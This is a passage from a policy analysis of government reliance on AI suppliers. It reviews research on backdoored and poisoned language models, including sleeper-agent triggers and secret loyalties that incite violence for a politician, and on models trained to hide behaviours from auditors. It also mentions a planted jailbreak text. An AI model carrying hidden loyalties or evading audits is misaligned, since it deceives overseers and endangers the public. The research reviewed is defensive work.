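However, advice can come close to authority. If an officer has a few seconds to approve each target on a list, whoever shaped the list has most of the influence over the outcome. A false summary could also persuade officers that an unlawful order had come from the proper authority, but the officers would still have to carry out the order, and some would probably check. The second step of the argument therefore describes a possible future. Present use mostly shows how a government could get there by gradually removing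 human approvals.

Government use fits the third step much better. GenAI.mil relied on Gemini alone for almost nine months, and the Pentagon's classified work relied on Claude. The fourth step is partly a technical question, and researchers have tested it by planting behaviours in their own models.

### What experiments have planted

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully until a trigger appeared, meaning a word or circumstance that sets off a planted behaviour. One trigger was the current year in the system prompt, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). The models passed standard safety evaluations.

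Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models the usual safety training, which rewards good answers and corrects bad ones, including bad ones that testers deliberately provoke. The planted behaviour could survive all of this training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that training against provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger better, so the model seemed safer than it was.

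This remains the main reason to doubt that a buyer could clean up a suspect model with more safety training, though later research is a little more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised training method that was better at removing planted behaviours from the models its developers tested, even when they did not know the trigger.

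The *Sleeper Agents* team controlled the training of its models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied what someone could do by only adding documents to the training data. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

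For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 620,000 was poisoned. An inspector choosing documents at random would need to read about 430,000 to have an even chance of finding a poisoned one.

Making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it serve a politician. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour would survive the further training a company gives a model before release. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour. Their result therefore shows that a large training set dilutes this kind of attack less than people had assumed, but it does not show that an outsider could plant a loyalty in a finished frontier model.

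Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a case closer to the one that worries Davidson. They built what they describe as the first test models with a narrow hidden loyalty, in three sizes from 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. If a user held extreme views that would help one particular politician, the models encouraged that user to act on them, even by violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

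The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it. When the researchers substituted a different politician, it appeared in at most 1 percent. Results were similar for all three model sizes.

Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 training examples to instill the loyalty, but fewer than 900 to make a model repeat a fixed sentence after a fixed phrase. The large number of examples should help a company catch an outsider, who would have to get all that suspicious material past its staff. It helps much less against an insider who chooses the training data.

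### How well auditors find it

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) tested whether people could find a planted goal without knowing what it was. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used during training, then asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

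Accounts differ on how well asking the model directly worked. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questions never worked under realistic conditions in that research, while *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes "mixed success". Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate. The finding that access matters is better supported, because later experiments also found that auditors do badly when they can only talk to a model and do not know what to look for.

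Lamerton and Roger varied what the auditor knew about their own models. They used five prompting methods to draw out the loyalty, and included versions of the model in which they had mixed more harmless data into the loyalty training. Some auditors knew only that a model might have a hidden objective, others that it might have a hidden loyalty, and others the exact circumstance that triggered the loyalty. None of the 3,150 answers across these three conditions produced a confirmed detection.

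Knowing the politician's name helped somewhat. Direct questions then exposed the loyalty in up to 17 percent of answers, but most other methods did worse, and no method exceeded about 3 percent on the models with diluted training. Even auditors who knew everything had trouble with false alarms. An automated auditing agent drew loyal-looking behaviour in 40 percent of its conversations with the smallest trained model, but in 70 percent of its conversations with the same model without the loyalty training.

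The samples were fairly small, and the auditors never looked inside the models. The loyalty was also so narrow that it sometimes failed to appear when it should have, which made it harder to find but less useful to an attacker.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of planted behaviours in *AuditBench*. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent.

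Tools that examined a model's internal activity helped less than the best prompting tools. This is consistent with the results of Marks and colleagues, whose successful teams were people who had the training data as well as the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their AI investigator often failed to use a tool or to recognise the evidence the tool produced. A better investigator might do better with the same tools.

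Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. The best tool worked in almost 87 percent of investigations of the easiest group of models, but gave little help with the hardest group. A supplier intent on deceiving a buyer would presumably try to make a model like those in the hardest group. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so these success rates do not show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

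Searching the weights for a fixed trigger works better. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models that researchers had trained to give a fixed output after a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5 percent of the time. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. The scanner was also less consistent when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which takes a different form each time.

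Some methods can give investigators a lead on a hidden behaviour without triggering it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests one on a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt opens with a marker for deployment. The method put phrases about being deployed at the top of its list of suspicious inputs, although none of them triggered the sentence. A human investigator could then have tried variations on those phrases.

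Researchers have also built detectors that read a model's internal activity as it answers. On models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, these detectors separated harmful answers from normal ones almost perfectly, even though the researchers built them without using the trigger. Because such a detector recognises the behaviour when it happens, it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing one for delivery. Lamerton and Roger note that nobody has established whether it would work on models trained to defeat it.

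Checking the training data is another option. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate random samples of 100 conversations from their training sets. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, the monitor gave its highest rating to seven, and five of those were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, it gave that rating to three, and one of those was poisoned. It therefore missed more than half of the poisoned conversations expected in each sample, but finding even one could start an investigation. The government can rarely make this check, because suppliers don't share their training data.

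### Objections and replies

Anyone who tried to plant control in a frontier model during training would risk exposure by a colleague, because training takes many people and leaves records. The change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 shows that one person can get around a company's review, but editing a prompt is much easier than interfering with training unnoticed.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a plotter may need fewer colleagues once AI systems do most of a company's research. The plotter would still have to instruct those systems in ordinary language, and the company could monitor the instructions. The post also warns that senior executives might bypass this monitoring. Monitoring is therefore a strong safeguard against a junior employee acting alone, but a much weaker one against the people who run the company.

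Trained loyalty may also be unreliable. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. People would soon notice a loyalty that spread to unrelated behavior in this way. According to the LessWrong post, however, two recent experiments, including Lamerton and Roger's, planted loyalties that did not spread. Even so, a 70 percent success rate in conversations resembling the training would worry anyone planning a coup. If a plan needed ten independent decisions to go the right way, each with a 70 percent chance, it would succeed less than 3 percent of the time. Copies of one model would probably succeed or fail together more often than if their decisions were independent, but the plotter could not safely test this.

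A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, because it replaces the human staff who might have controlled it. If its goals differed from the plotter's, it could take power for itself. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but it would not protect the public from a reckless one.

Nobody has publicly identified a hidden loyalty deliberately planted in a deployed frontier model. The closest case is Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who made it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses the case to show that a deployed model can favour one person's opinions. The case does not show that anyone planned this, or that Grok would have acted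 for Musk in any other way.

Banerjee and Aarne also report that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on public code repositories where a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had planted text, and that the text let users bypass the model's safety limits. If their account is right, an outsider has already planted a behaviour in a widely used model. But anyone who knows about this bypass can use it, whereas a planted loyalty would serve a particular person.

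The lack of public cases of hidden loyalties is some evidence against the danger in public models, which many outsiders study. It is weaker evidence about versions made for classified networks, which few outsiders can examine. There would be no public case if a hidden loyalty had succeeded, as is often argued, or if none existed, so the argument is not evidence that one exists.

Today's models may also not be capable enough. Banerjee and Aarne write that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone across many situations without a trigger. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note from Forethought, says that data poisoning could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts in AI research. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that a lack of agency may not hold models back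 for long. But the agents were not secretly working for anyone, and breaking into a company is much easier than keeping up a deception for months.

The capability objection therefore gives governments some time, but it doesn't justify ignoring the problem. A government that waits until models are capable enough for a hidden loyalty to be dangerous may already depend on such a model, and replacing it could take months. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude.

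### What acceptance testing can and cannot rule out

Acceptance testing means the checks a buyer runs on a model before putting it into use. The value of a passed test depends on how often the test catches the problem. If *p* is the probability of a planted behaviour before the test, *d* the chance that the test catches one, and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags a clean model, the probability after a pass is:

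p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

This example assumes a 1 percent chance that a model has a planted behaviour, and a test that never raises false alarms. The detection rates below come from experiments on different behaviours, mostly in models much smaller than the largest ones, so the results are only a rough guide.

| Test and type of behaviour | Detection rate | Chance of a planted behaviour after a pass |
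|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed output after a trigger | 88% | About 1 in 800 |
| Best tool in AuditBench, mixed behaviours | 58% | About 1 in 240 |
| Chat only in AuditBench, mixed behaviours | 35.5% | About 1 in 150 |
| Prompting by Lamerton and Roger's auditors who did not know the politician, narrow loyalty | 0% found | Still about 1 in 100 |

Ordinary tests can largely rule out problems that appear often. Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage that makes a model less capable is relatively easy to detect, because it lowers scores on performance tests. They also expect standard evaluations to catch a broad political bias. If an agency has the weights, it can scan them for simple triggers, though researchers have yet to show that this works on the largest models.

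A buyer cannot rule out a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is more hopeful about detecting secret loyalties, because a loyal model must favour someone, which narrows what to test for. The post estimates that the interests most worth testing for belong to about 25 people, such as company chiefs and senior officials, or up to 2,000 if technical staff are included.

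But an auditor also has to guess the circumstances, and Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly failed even when they knew the name. Testing 25 people in 40 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations, which a government could probably afford. Testing all 2,000 people would take 1.6 million. In either case, the right situation might not be among the 40. The list of people would also have to include the testers' own superiors, who might not allow it.

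Most agencies have little more access to a model than the team that failed in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. Where practicable, civilian agencies are supposed to avoid demanding a model's weights. The Pentagon tests Claude Gov with prompts that resemble its intended uses, so the tests would probably not detect a loyalty that appeared only during a constitutional crisis.

A pass also applies only to what the testers examined, so each new version of a model needs new tests. Microsoft's scanner does not check the stored memory or the software around a model, so it would miss a hostile instruction that an administrator added to the system prompt after approval. The safety filter needs its own tests. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a filter. The filter's normal performance changed so little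 that testers could have missed the weakness.

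## What a requirement for several suppliers would change

A buyer that cannot rule out a hidden flaw in a model can at least buy from several suppliers, so that it doesn't rely on that model alone. This is also the obvious protection against a company withdrawing its service. US rules and bills encourage agencies to use several suppliers, but they mostly cover how agencies buy models, and much less what agencies do when they lose access to one.

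### What the rules require

The main rule for civilian agencies is M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a White House budget office memorandum of 3 April 2025. In it, Vought (2025) warned agencies against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". The memorandum applies to contracts put out for bids from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts extended after that date. OpenAI and Anthropic made their first $1 offers in August 2025, so the memorandum may not have covered the earliest orders.

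Some of its instructions are stricter than others, so two agencies could both comply and have very different protection against lock-in. Agencies must include contract terms that reduce the risk of switching becoming too expensive, but they can choose which ones. Examples include handing over knowledge to a successor, keeping data and models portable, and giving the agency rights to code written under the contract. When agencies invite bids, they are told only that they "should" ask for offers that reduce lock-in. Vought merely encouraged them to require a supplier to go back to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

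Vought also suggested favouring suppliers that don't require minimum spending or offer exclusive discounts. The newer OneGov agreements have no minimum, but half-price ChatGPT until the end of 2028 could still encourage an agency to spend most of its budget with OpenAI.

M-25-22 exempts the intelligence agencies and, like M-26-04, does not apply to national security systems, so it would not have covered the Pentagon's use of Claude in intelligence and targeting.

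The War Department said in May 2026 that it would keep building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock" for classified networks. That statement was in a press release and is not binding. The department did not say how many models it would keep available for a task or how quickly it should be able to switch between them. Hegseth's January order on modular designs has more force, but the department's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in statute.

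Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, want to write stronger rules into law. They first proposed their bill in December 2024, when Warren complained that "all of our eggs are in one giant Silicon Valley basket", according to MeriTalk. They reintroduced it in May 2025 as the *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025*, which went to the Armed Services Committee and will bind the Pentagon only if Congress passes it.

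Under the bill, the Pentagon would have to hold a competition for every purchase of cloud computing, data infrastructure or a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model with at least a billion weights. It would have to give priority to technology that lets data and programs move between cloud companies, unless doing so was infeasible or would substantially endanger national security. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would report every year on concentration in the AI market, and the Pentagon would publish a version of each report.

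But an agency could hold a fair competition every five years, give all its work to the best bidder and depend on that company until the next competition. Neither M-25-22 nor the Warren–Schmitt bill requires an agency to keep a second model ready.

Congress has also put AI rules into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. Parts of the act for fiscal year 2026 could make it quicker to admit a replacement model. Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud-hosted services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a framework for assessing and overseeing models among the act's most important provisions. A committee draft, summarised in Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance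 AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*, had called for a standardised assessment framework by June 2027. If officials assessed every model in the same way, they could compare possible replacements with the current model before they needed to switch.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 was still unfinished in mid-October 2026. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had by then passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require the Pentagon's AI office to write a framework for quickly adding models to its shared platforms. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a department-wide system for running AI agents. That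 system could make it easier to switch suppliers if agents from any supplier can use it, or harder if the department builds it around one supplier's tools.

Both chambers would also give the government broader rights to technical data and software, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). With such rights, the Pentagon could usually give one integrator's connecting software to another integrator instead of paying for it twice. The Senate committee's version covers only noncommercial products and services, so it would probably leave out most of what a model supplier sells. The provisions on rights, testing and speed of approval would make a second supplier easier to use but would not require one.

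### What it takes to switch

An office with accounts at two companies may still be unable to move its work from one to the other. For example, a supplier might withdraw a model that an intelligence unit uses to sort 1,000 field reports a day by urgency.

The unit needs its data in a form that the second model can use. The original reports are easy to move if the unit kept copies outside the first supplier's product, but its search index may not be. Many search tools rely on a particular model to turn each document into a list of numbers that a different supplier's model cannot use. The unit would have to rebuild the index from the original text.

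Prompts are text, so staff can easily copy them from one supplier's model to another's, but the second model may respond differently. For example, staff might have added a sentence to stop the first model from marking everything urgent, and that sentence could make the second model miss real emergencies. Agents are harder to move because they also have stored files, permissions and connections to other software. To rebuild an agent, staff would need a separate record of what it does and what it can access.

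A common interface lets the unit's other software send requests in one format to any model. Engineers can then switch models by changing a setting, but this does not ensure that the new model's answers are good. The unit could check by testing both models on the same 500 old reports, after experienced analysts had agreed on how urgent each one was. A score of 90 percent on 500 reports has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so a model that scored 88 percent might be just as good.

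Agencies that run their own evaluations under M-25-22 must choose the test data themselves. They should keep it from the supplier, which could otherwise train its model on the answers. A unit with two models would have to repeat the test for every new version of either one, or it might discover in an emergency that its results were out of date.

Finally, the unit needs to rehearse. For a few days each quarter, it could send all its work to the second model and time the change. A rehearsal would reveal problems that a test of 500 reports would miss, such as a missing permission or too little computing capacity at the second supplier. It would be expensive, since someone has to pay for machines that are idle most of the time, and the Pentagon is already short of capacity for classified work. This probably explains why officials prefer signing another agreement to practising a switch, but they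 can learn little from an agreement alone about how long a switch would take.

The removal of Claude, which took about seven months, is the closest the Pentagon has come to a full test of replacing an AI supplier. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. Some of the press reports they cite date from March, so they may underestimate the department's later progress. The department could address their doubt by publishing a comparison of the new models with Claude on the same tasks.

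### When suppliers fail together

Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, and their failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 percent, which is one in 8,000. Now add a 2 percent chance of an event that stops all of them. With *n* suppliers, a chance *p* that each fails separately and a chance *c* of the shared event, the chance of losing every model is:

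c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

For three suppliers this is about 2.01 percent, roughly 160 times the earlier figure. The percentages are invented, but any shared cause much more likely than three separate failures would produce a similar pattern.

| Suppliers | All fail, separate causes only | All fail, with the shared cause | At least one fails, separate causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% | 5% |
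| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.01% | 14.3% |

Adding a second supplier removes most of the risk of being left with no supplier. A third adds very little protection if a single cause could disable all of them at once. Halving the chance of that shared cause, from 2 percent to 1 percent, would help far more than signing a fourth supplier.

The last column shows that the chance of at least one supplier failing is almost three times as high with three suppliers as with one. This hardly matters if the other two can take over the work. But if one model sorts reports, another writes software and the third plans supply routes, and none can do another's job, each failure interrupts something. An agency that buys three models and never prepares to switch between them could have more interruptions than before, although each would affect less of its work.

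The cloud is probably the most likely shared cause of failure. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office noted in a summary of the Warren–Schmitt bill that the Pentagon had awarded $9 billion in cloud contracts to Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. These four, Amazon through AWS, make up half of the Pentagon's list for classified AI. If two suppliers' models run in one company's data centres, a fault there could stop both. The bill's preference for technology that works across clouds would reduce this risk, but M-25-22 has no similar requirement.

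Integrators and shared platforms create the same problem closer to the user. Analysts who work in Maven reach every model through Palantir's software, so a fault in Maven could cut them off from all the models at once. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* reported that the tools covered by the May agreements would be available through GenAI.mil. If so, the administrators of one website would control access to all of them. Vought suggests agencies could favour bidders that disclose which subcontractors and integrators they use. An agency that compared these disclosures might find that its two suppliers relied on the same company.

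Most suppliers use Nvidia's chips, although Google also designs its own. A chip shortage could make an outage spread, although it would not stop a model already running. If three models share the work equally and one fails, the other two each have to handle 50 percent more requests. If the shortage has left them without spare machines, they could slow down or fail too.

Suppliers may also share contract terms. The Pentagon wants an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, so if it used the clause for something most suppliers found unacceptable, several might decline to renew around the same time. A government order broader than the one that interrupted Claude Fable 5 could also affect many suppliers at once.

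### Withdrawal and hidden tampering

If a supplier withdraws a model, officials notice immediately and can switch to a tested replacement. If someone secretly changes the model, officials have no reason to switch unless something alerts them to the change.

Having more suppliers can make tampering more likely, because each company has its own staff and executives who might attempt it. If each model has a 1 percent chance of containing a planted behaviour, the chance that at least one of three does is about 3 percent. A plotter may need only one compromised model, if it handles the right task.

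The models therefore have to check one another. In the example of the intelligence unit, all three could rate every report, and an analyst could read any report they disagreed on. Someone who wanted to hide a report would then have to tamper with all three. Even if the unit accepted the majority's rating, that person would have to tamper with two. If tampering with each model is independent, the chance that at least two of the three contain a planted behaviour is about 0.03 percent, or one in 3,400.

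To check each report, the unit would pay for three answers instead of one. Even trustworthy models often give different answers. If they did so for 10 percent of the reports, analysts would have 100 extra reports to read every day and might start approving them without much thought. The unit could save money by checking only a random sample, but it might then miss a behaviour that appeared only once, during a crisis. Comparing answers also works better for ratings than for long summaries, because two good summaries can leave out different things.

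A lack of independence may be an even bigger problem here than with outages. Suppliers train their models on much of the same public text, so documents that an attacker puts online could end up in the training data of several models. Whoever runs the software that compares the models' answers could also hide disagreements.

Congress has instead tried to make tampering harder at each company. Section 1513 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). The framework must address poisoned training data and deliberate tampering, and it covers models' weights and the data and methods used to develop them. It will bind contractors once the Pentagon writes it into its contract rules. Like other internal checks, it would restrain junior staff better than a company's leaders.

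### The power to refuse

The main objection to having several suppliers is that it weakens good refusals along with bad ones. If one company refuses a president's abusive request, he can ask its competitors. If each company independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing, a president with one supplier has a 20 percent chance of getting what he wants. With three suppliers his chance is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, and with eight it is 83 percent.

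Each company's decision would depend partly on what it expected the others to do. A supplier that expects a competitor to accept an abusive request knows that if it refuses, it will lose the contract and the abuse will happen anyway. It may also remember that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and signed with Anthropic's competitors. But several companies might refuse together if the request were shocking enough or their employees threatened to leave.

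A common interface to several models lets software send a request that one model refuses straight to another, without the official having to ask anyone. The strictest model's trained limits then have little effect, because the system will do whatever its most permissive model will do. An agency could prevent this by requiring a person to review refused requests before any other model receives them. But the Pentagon wants fewer refusals, so it might not want such a rule.

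Emil Michael thinks a company should not have this power. Toh and Mullins quote him as saying that "you can't put the rules and the policies of the United States military" into the hands of one company. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain him, but none of them chose Anthropic's chief executive. A company might also refuse for a bad reason, such as pressure from a foreign customer or its owner's political views. Ukraine's soldiers had no say when Elon Musk reportedly cut their Starlink coverage during an offensive. Toh and Mullins criticize the Pentagon's approach, but they too object to Silicon Valley's "outsized role in shaping the conduct of war".

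This is a good argument about lawful policy, but it is weaker when the order is unlawful, because winning an election does not entitle a president to break the law. Military courts can convict a soldier for carrying out a clearly illegal order, so the armed forces already expect some people to refuse. If AI takes over more of those people's work, a supplier may be one of the few left who can refuse. A seizure of power might be over in days, before the courts could rule against the president.

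However, this reply does not justify every limit a company might set. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans also covered analysis that current law may permit, and reasonable people disagree about whether a supplier should be able to block such analysis. A company can also misjudge the law, especially if it sees only part of a classified operation.

Relying on one company would not be a dependable safeguard either. The president's officials choose the supplier, so they could choose one they expected to cooperate, and the country would then have neither a second supplier nor one likely to refuse. A sole supplier's refusal would matter most if it came as a surprise during a crisis, because officials would have no tested replacement. That is an advantage of having one supplier, but the military would be just as unable to replace the company if its owner refused on a whim during a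 war.

It therefore seems better to have several suppliers and put the most important limits into law, where they apply to every supplier. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 bill would do part of this by writing the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into statute, including standards for human judgment and a set of prohibited uses. If Congress prohibited a use, an "any lawful use" clause would no longer cover it, and a company could not win a contract by allowing it.

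A president willing to break the law might ignore these limits too, so someone outside his circle would have to find out if he did. The Senate committee's bill would create a central repository for incident reports. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a separate proposal for new reporting requirements, along with voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Having several suppliers could help, because an official who took an unlawful request from one company to the next would leave witnesses at each.

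## What hosting models on government machines would change

Buying from several suppliers protects an agency only while at least one of them is willing to serve it. A government that hosts a model on its own machines can keep using it even if every supplier refuses. France is moving its armed forces toward hosting models this way, while Britain has relied mainly on access to American companies.

### France's agreement with Mistral

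On 16 December 2025, the French armed forces ministry awarded a framework agreement to Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, and it announced the award on 8 January 2026. The agreement runs for three years at an undisclosed price, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. All the armed services can use Mistral's models, software and engineers, and so can public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, names drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robot unit called Pendragon as uses of the partnership.

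The public statements leave some doubt about where the models run. Mistral promised to deploy them on "France's own infrastructure", as Marchandon (2026) reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The French wording, quoted in LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*, means only "French infrastructure", which could include a commercial data centre. A separate €6 million civilian agreement allows hosting on Mistral's own machines, with the French cloud company Outscale or in the administrations' data centres, depending on how sensitive the data is, according to KultureGeek's *La France renforce son accord avec Mistral pour l'IA dans les ministères*.

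The armed forces probably keep their sensitive work on their own machines. They have a classified supercomputer, Asgard, and LeMagIT reports that they generally restrict non-European software to non-sensitive uses inside their protected data centres.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath in May that customers who run the company's software on their own machines pay for the hardware, a licence and help from Mistral's staff (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). On those terms the ministry would hold a working copy of the weights. Mistral has said it will fine-tune models on defence data, which means adjusting their weights with further training. It is not public whether the ministry may retrain Mistral's proprietary models without the company, or keep running them after the agreement ends in December 2028.

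The ministry also has a fallback in GenIAl, a platform it opened on military servers in December 2024, with a chatbot and tools for translation and summaries. GenIAl had more than 100,000 users by the end of 2025. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the ministry replaces them regularly. If Mistral withdrew, office staff would still have an assistant, and the ministry would still have people who know how to install a new model. It would have more trouble replacing tools that Mistral had built for one purpose, such as naval planning.

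### Britain's agreements and the American export order

Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Both are non-binding statements of intent about using AI in public services and working together on safety, and neither gives the government a copy of the model weights. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir on software for military planning and targeting, with work that could be worth up to £750 million over five years. Palantir builds other companies' language models into its software, so the ministry could keep all its data in Britain and still depend on another American company for the model.

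The June 2026 order that interrupted Claude Fable 5 showed that this dependence can leave an ally without access to a model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every location outside the United States, and that the administration was blocking foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the decision "simply cartoonish" and singled out Britain as a country it would shut out, Fortune (2026) reported.

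A British agency that used Fable 5 online would have lost it that day. A copy in a British government data centre would have kept running, but the order could have stopped Anthropic's staff from repairing or replacing it. American export rules can still apply to a product after it leaves the country, so British lawyers might have advised against using the copy.

Britain's close relations with these companies let its AI Security Institute test new American models, sometimes before their release, so British officials may know more about a model's faults than most customers do. That knowledge helps them decide whether to rely on a model, but it doesn't help them keep access to it.

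France has not escaped American influence either. Mistral runs its models on Nvidia chips. In July 2026 it agreed to rent thousands of these chips to Microsoft and to offer its models through Azure, including on machines with no connection to Microsoft's cloud. Alliancy's *Microsoft-Mistral* points out that American law still applies to a French model on an American company's platform. A chip embargo would leave France's existing chips running, but it would make adding capacity or training new models much harder.

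Mistral's foreign customers in turn depend on France. The company has contracts with the armed forces of Luxembourg and Singapore, and Mensch told the inquiry that export controls apply to Mistral's technology. Luxembourg could therefore face an order from the French government like the one Britain faced from the US government, unless it holds its own copy of the model.

### Three grades of independence

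How much independence a state gains from hosting depends on what it is allowed to do with the weights.

| | Supplier's model on government machines | Open weights the state adapts | Model the state trains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The state has a copy; the supplier keeps the original | The state and anyone else who downloads them | The state |
| Who may change them | Usually only the supplier | The state, within the licence | The state |
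| If the supplier withdraws | The copy runs, but no new versions arrive | The state can keep adapting the version it has | There is no model supplier to withdraw |
| What the state still needs | New versions and often the supplier's staff | Engineers, chips and a better base model from time to time | Researchers, training data and far more chips |

Mistral's proprietary models would give France the independence described in the left-hand column. A copy of a supplier's model does not automatically come with permission to improve it. Trope explains that the Pentagon usually seeks the rights to operate and maintain equipment and to train people to use it, and that these rights do not usually cover upgrades. A ministry that wants to retrain a hosted model has to negotiate that right separately.

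GenIAl's models come from the middle column, and so does Mistral Medium 3.5, which has open weights. A ministry's own engineers can train such a model on classified reports without showing the reports to any company. They can also remove refusals that block legitimate work. But the base model still reflects its developer's choices, and the developer can stop publishing new models. European companies became more interested in open weights after the June order, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI louera ses GPU Nvidia à Microsoft*, and some of that interest was in Chinese models. A defence ministry would have more reason than a company to worry about what a Chinese developer had put into the training.

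The Pentagon's agreements with Nvidia and Reflection could let its engineers adapt AI models on an air-gapped network with nobody from either company present. Nvidia publishes a family of open-weight models called Nemotron, and Reflection was founded to make open models. The engineers would need the weights and permission to change them, which the May announcement did not promise, and the department could instead use Nvidia mainly for chips. Neither agreement would give the department a model of its own, although Nvidia also publishes much of Nemotron's training data and methods, which would be a useful start toward building one.

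Training a competitive model is beyond most defence budgets. Mensch said Mistral was spending a billion euros on research and development this year. The French ministry set aside €130 million for defence AI in 2024 and planned to double that by the end of its current spending plan. Even the doubled sum would pay for only about a quarter of Mistral's research, and Mistral's models still trail those of its American and Chinese competitors. A state could afford to train a small model for one job, such as recognising ships in radar images, but for general work it would probably do better to adapt another developer's model.

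### What changes when the model moves in

Suppose a ministry uses a supplier's online service to summarise intelligence reports, then moves the same model to its own air-gapped machine. The supplier can no longer switch the model off or replace it overnight. It also stops receiving the ministry's prompts, which might have revealed which countries the analysts were studying. Neither an order from the supplier's government nor a rogue employee at its headquarters could affect the running copy.

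Moving a model to government machines would not change its answers at first, because the training that shaped them is already in the weights. Any limits trained into the model would remain, as they did in the Pentagon's copies of Claude Gov, and so would any hidden loyalty.

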